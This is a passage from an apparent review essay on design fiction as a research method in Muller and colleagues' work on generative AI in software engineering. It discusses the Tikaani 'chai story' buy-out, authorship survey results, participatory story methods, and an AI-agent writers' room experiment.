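The employer can argue that it paid for the work, that the records were a by-product of it, and that it already owns the code. It is also offering a bonus equal to 18 months of base pay. But paying for someone's code is not obviously the same as paying for the ability to produce more code after they leave. Tikaani may have brought many of these skills to the job and will need them in the next one. If v-Tikaani did the whole job, the saved salary would cover the bonus in a year and a half, ignoring the cost of building and running the model. The company might then use it for decades.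 Tikaani would still have a little bargaining power, since the offer includes possible consulting work to keep improving the model.

Giving Tikaani ownership of the records would not solve every problem, because work records also contain information about other people. Yu was Tikaani's mentor, so Yu's files may well include Tikaani's questions and early mistakes. Yu agreed to the buy-out, but nobody in the story asks Tikaani about that material. Tikaani's own records may also be used even if Tikaani declines BOGIE, because YPP already draws on team members' past projects and the offer doesn't specify what happens to the records of people who refuse.

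There is better evidence on authorship. Weisz and colleagues separated it from ownership in their survey because IBM owns the intellectual property its employees produce, regardless of who they feel wrote it. When developers looked at the assistant's code but implemented the function themselves, 57.5 percent considered themselves the sole author. When they pasted its code in unchanged, 53.7 percent named the assistant as sole author. When they pasted the code and then modified it, 64.4 percent saw the authorship as shared. Nearly 40 percent thought it was shared even when the assistant contributed only an idea. One respondent wanted any attribution system to avoid stealing recognition from developers.

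Among the developers, 89.2 percent said that they had a responsibility to keep copyrighted material out of their code, and 96.2 percent said that the assistant did. A program cannot pay damages or be fired, so in practice the assistant's responsibility falls on whoever builds and supplies it, which here was IBM, the developers' own employer.

Authorship would matter in a buy-out like BOGIE, even though the company owns all the code. YPP has written most of Tikaani's recent code, and Tikaani has chosen its examples, edited its drafts and caught its mistakes. Unless the records show who did what, a model trained on them could learn YPP's habits instead of Tikaani's. The company would then be paying Tikaani for a copy of software it already owns.

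## Fiction as a research method in Muller's work

The 2022 chai story is one of several fictions that Muller has used in research, and they differ mainly in who wrote them. The researchers wrote all of the chai story themselves. In earlier projects they wrote part of a story and asked other people to continue it, and in 2025 Muller and two colleagues had four AI agents do the writing. The choice of writer affects what anyone can learn from a story, because researchers who write alone can only include problems they have thought of.

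### Unfinished stories

Liao and Muller's *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions* starts from a problem in machine ethics. Developers can give an AI system fixed moral rules or have it learn values from people's choices, such as whom they think a runaway trolley should hit. Both approaches can miss what matters to the people a particular system will affect. To find out what does, Liao and Muller proposed participatory design fictions, in which researchers write a story about one technology, stop it at a decision, and ask the people affected to continue it.

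In one of their stories, two parents are returning to full-time work after the arrival of their baby, Ariel, and need a nanny for an extra hour or two each day. They visit the Bot Store website, copy the specifications of their friends' robot nanny and start to personalize them. The story then has a gap for the participant to fill. Participants needed no knowledge of robotics because most people know how to shop online. Having to choose features made them say what they cared about.

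Six volunteers took part individually, and a group tried a version of the task at a 2017 workshop. Interviews let the researchers ask people for their reasons and hear which values they put first. People who wrote their answers were more willing to explore what happened after the purchase. The group listed the features the shop should offer, because its members might not have been able to agree on one nanny.

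Participants wanted a robot nanny that was punctual and never had accidents. They also mentioned matters specific to raising a child, such as family traditions and the baby's social development. They differed widely on privacy and on how much the robot should decide for itself.

The most instructive response was to another unfinished story, in which the owner of an apple orchard had to choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants refused to choose, and one suggestion was to employ people for the most expensive varieties and use robots for the others. The researchers had built the conflict into the story and needed other people to point out that the owner had more than two options.

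Liao and Muller also hoped that AI systems could learn values from stories like these. They did not test the idea. The disagreements over privacy show one difficulty, which is that someone would still have to decide whose answer the system should follow.

### Three stories about misuse

In *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI*, Houde, Liao and colleagues (2020), eight researchers including Muller, used fiction to look for harms. They wrote three half-page stories, each in two parts. In the first parts, set in 2020, a website called MakeMyStory turns other people's writing into "new" work, an insurer refuses to pay for Jane's emphysema treatment because of a faked video of her smoking at a wedding, and a murder trial depends on whether a recording from a train platform is genuine. In the second parts, set in 2030, derivative books have flooded Amazon, insurers routinely use faked evidence,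 and nobody can tell which recordings in past trials were real.

Six software engineers from IBM, all experienced in AI, discussed the three stories in about 45 minutes, and the researchers varied the order. After reading a first part, each engineer imagined the worst misuse of generative AI ten years later. Only then did the researchers reveal their own 2030. They went on to ask seven questions:

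1. Is the scenario plausible?
2. Is it a serious problem?
3. Can you make it worse?
4. Can you make it better?
5. Can anything prevent it?
6. Is there a way out?
7. Who should improve it?

Asking for the engineers' ideas first was a good precaution. If they had read the researchers' ending first, many of their ideas would probably have been variations on it.

The engineers disagreed about how plausible such futures were. Some thought they were inevitable because fakes were getting cheaper and people are often malicious. Others thought laws, markets and better detection would limit fakes, and pointed out that societies have generally been good at authenticating things they care about, such as money and passports. The engineers also disagreed about how serious these futures were, since those who found a future implausible did not worry about it much. But even a rare fake could do great harm,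 because one false entry in a health record might cause someone to lose their insurance.

The paper does not say how many participants were on each side, and with six colleagues from one company a count would mean little. Their reasons are more useful because other people can check them, for example by following whether detection keeps up with generation. The engineers had more detailed ideas about technical defenses than about laws, as one might expect from their jobs. Houde and colleagues wanted more varied participants in future.

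The engineers' views on quality also shifted during the sessions. When they described their own futures, they suggested that machine-written text might be better than human writing for some purposes. After reading the researchers' futures, they worried that quality would fall as new fakes built on old ones, creating an "echo chamber of cyber-generated nonsense". Houde and colleagues present such contrasts as a benefit of involving other people. The researchers' gloomy endings may also have influenced the engineers, though the engineers had also had more time to think by then.

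### The unfinished half of the chai story

In 2022 Muller and colleagues changed their subject from misuse by bad actors to ordinary workplaces, and went back to writing without participants. They produced a list of possible AI features, ordered from existing to futuristic, and the six value tensions. Design fiction has a tradition of publishing stories without data, but they called their own work "half-done" and planned to continue it with participatory methods to include more people's opinions and hopes.

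The two earlier projects suggest how they could do this. They could stop the story at the BOGIE offer and ask developers what Tikaani should do and why. They could also ask managers to rewrite the offer, which would bring in the employer's point of view. Judging by the orchard story, some participants would reject the choice between accepting and declining. They might propose different terms, such as a payment for each year the company uses v-Tikaani.

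*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* gives some idea of what mixed groups can contribute. In six two-hour workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed scenarios about AI clones of managers, trained on the managers' work communications. Participants thought a clone could attend meetings, pass on information, handle routine tasks and extend a manager's guidance to more people. Managers and workers both worried about who would be accountable for a clone's actions and whether they themselves would become replaceable. The chai story presents the worry about becoming replaceable only from the developer's side.

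Muller, Weisz, Houde and Ross returned to the story in 2024 with a 15-page paper for CHIWORK, a symposium on human-computer interaction for work. The 2022 subtitle was "A Design Fiction about Generative AI for Software Engineering". The 2024 subtitle, "Value Tensions in the Tokenization of Future Human-AI Collaborative Work", covers collaborative work in general and emphasizes tokenization.

### A story by four AI agents

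In *Story Arena*, Weisz, Muller and Varshney (2025) built a simulated writers' room in which AI agents wrote a design fiction about software engineering. They named three of the agents after their own initials, JW, MM and KV, and each researcher wrote their agent a short statement about the future of the profession. They told the fourth agent, AI, that it had a stake in the future under discussion and should form its own opinions. Each agent used a different language model, assigned at random: Mistral Large for JW, Phi 4 for MM, Granite 3.3 Instruct for KV and Llama 4 Maverick for AI.

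The agents worked in three phases. During ideation, each one separately proposed a genre, setting, characters, plot and conflict, along with a "shape", meaning the pattern of the main character's good and bad fortune. During consensus, they took turns arguing for their ideas until all had yielded, and then each wrote a private summary of the group's decisions. The private summaries were meant to preserve some differences between the agents. During writing, they took turns adding one sentence at a time.

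The AI narrator of the resulting story, "The Code of Trust", has produced 50,000 lines of code in minutes. A developer called Alex asks why it chose a particular algorithm, and it replies only that the algorithm was optimal for the given parameters. Alex tests the code and finds nothing wrong but is still uneasy when agreeing to see where the partnership leads.

Weisz and colleagues found the story engaging and thought-provoking, and said it strengthened their commitment to designing AI that respects human agency and dignity. They also noticed signs of machine writing, including repeated use of "furrow", the word "tapestry" and at least one comma in every sentence. They were surprised that the agents used "they" for Alex, although Tikaani was also "they" in the 2022 story.

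This verdict seems generous. The researchers reached it themselves, and no readers confirmed it. They introduce the project as a way to ask AI about its own effects, but most of the themes came from their prompts. They instructed every agent to write about trust in an inscrutable AI, loss of control, and code on a scale that people can't comprehend. The fear of replacement was already in the MM statement. We can't tell from the story what, if anything, an AI thinks about the future of software engineering.

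Weisz and colleagues also quote Mark Blythe's warning that people must edit AI-generated material critically "to avoid formulaic solutionism". They published the story unaltered, though it would have benefited from editing. Alex's doubts have no consequences because the code is flawless, and there is no employer to impose a deadline or a penalty. The chai story gives readers something to argue about because YPP makes a serious mistake and company policy stops Tikaani from fixing it straight away.

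The MM statement describes a person who loves making early prototypes and fears that AI will take over that role. It ends with "I hate my life." Muller wrote the statement as a prompt, to give an agent a position to argue, so quoting it as Muller's testimony about work at IBM would be a mistake.

### Later uses

The chai story seems to have attracted little published discussion from people who did not write it. Weisz and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as an example of how fiction can highlight the consequences of present decisions, but Weisz and Muller were among its authors.

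In *Understanding the past, present, and future of design fictions*, Muller, Bardzell and colleagues proposed a 2020 workshop on design fiction. The eight authors included Blythe, as well as EunJeong Cheon and Norman Makoto Su, who had devised "futuristic autobiographies", in which participants complete a story that includes them as a character. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* cites the workshop proposal in explaining its own method.

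*The Competence Crisis* (Wessel, Feitosa and Kochanthara, 2026) cites "In the Data Kitchen", a 2018 design fiction on data science by Muller and Thomas Erickson, and includes its own story about a problem much like Tikaani's. In 2035, Jane Doe reviews a paper about connecting computers to human brains. Its authors let an AI choose Paxos, an algorithm that helps computers agree on data, without realizing that it would cause seizures if applied to continuous, noisy brain signals. Jane confirms the fault in five minutes with an old script of her own.

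Wessel and colleagues based this story on a survey of software engineering researchers, in which mentors worried that their students would lose deep skills. The survey is evidence of this worry, but not of how often such mistakes get past reviewers. Wessel and colleagues end with a plan of action, including more training in verifying AI output, whereas the 2022 paper ends with open questions.

### Thought experiments and forecasts

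None of these methods can show how likely a future is. Details make a story easier to believe but less likely to come true, since every one of them would have to happen. If the chai story depended on five independent developments, each with a 50 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five happening would be about 3 percent.

The authors also choose the outcomes. In the chai story, Tikaani is right about the module and the virobots work. A writer who wanted to defend the company could have had Tikaani's rewrite introduce a bug that harmed borrowers, and readers might then have drawn the opposite lesson about the approval policy. Neither version is evidence of how such a policy would work.

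Blythe and Encinas defend design fictions as thought experiments. They invented a Latvian author, Valdis Ozols, whose 1940 story "Infinite Music" is about a machine that composes and copyrights billions of tunes. An American corporation then claims ownership of every possible future melody. We can see from the story that copyright depends partly on how much effort it takes to write a tune, without building the machine. Similarly, we can discuss whether an employer should be able to buy the right to imitate Tikaani without knowing how good v-Tikaani would be.

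This defense works less well for the chai itself, because the story changes too many things at once. The company monitors Tikaani's mood, requires the drink, alters Tikaani's brain and threatens to report a low reading. A reader may find this horrible without knowing which part caused that reaction. Researchers could separate the parts by giving different readers different versions, such as one where the drink is optional and one where only Tikaani sees the readings.

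The margin notes can also settle questions that the authors wanted to leave open. According to a note on Tikaani's comfortable morning, the human's role has changed "mostly for the better". Tikaani is also a little bored and misses solving coding problems, so a reader could reasonably disagree, but the reader sees the note's verdict first. The notes usefully connect the story to research, but they could do that just as well after it. Houde and colleagues used a similar order in 2020, when they collected the engineers' ideas before showing their own.

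Some evidence suggests that it matters who writes the fiction. In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reviewed 32 studies that used design fiction and related methods to examine the ethics of technology. They found that the people who created the imagined future were often the ones who identified its ethical problems. Objects from an imagined future tended to bring out specific risks, such as privacy breaches, while stories tended to bring out broad implications and values, which fits Muller's choice of a story to explore value tensions.

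Mauri and colleagues included only studies that other researchers had cited and that made ethical reflection a central aim, so their review can't show how often the method fails to produce such reflection. They also excluded papers that presented a fiction without describing the process behind it. They report a common criticism that the field has been elitist, with designers imagining futures on behalf of everyone else.

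The criticism partly applies to the 2022 paper, since eight people from one company wrote the story, the notes and the list of tensions. They were well placed to think about developers, but YPP's mistake would also affect the borrowers. None of the six tensions concerns borrowers, and someone who had been turned down for a small loan might have added one that did.
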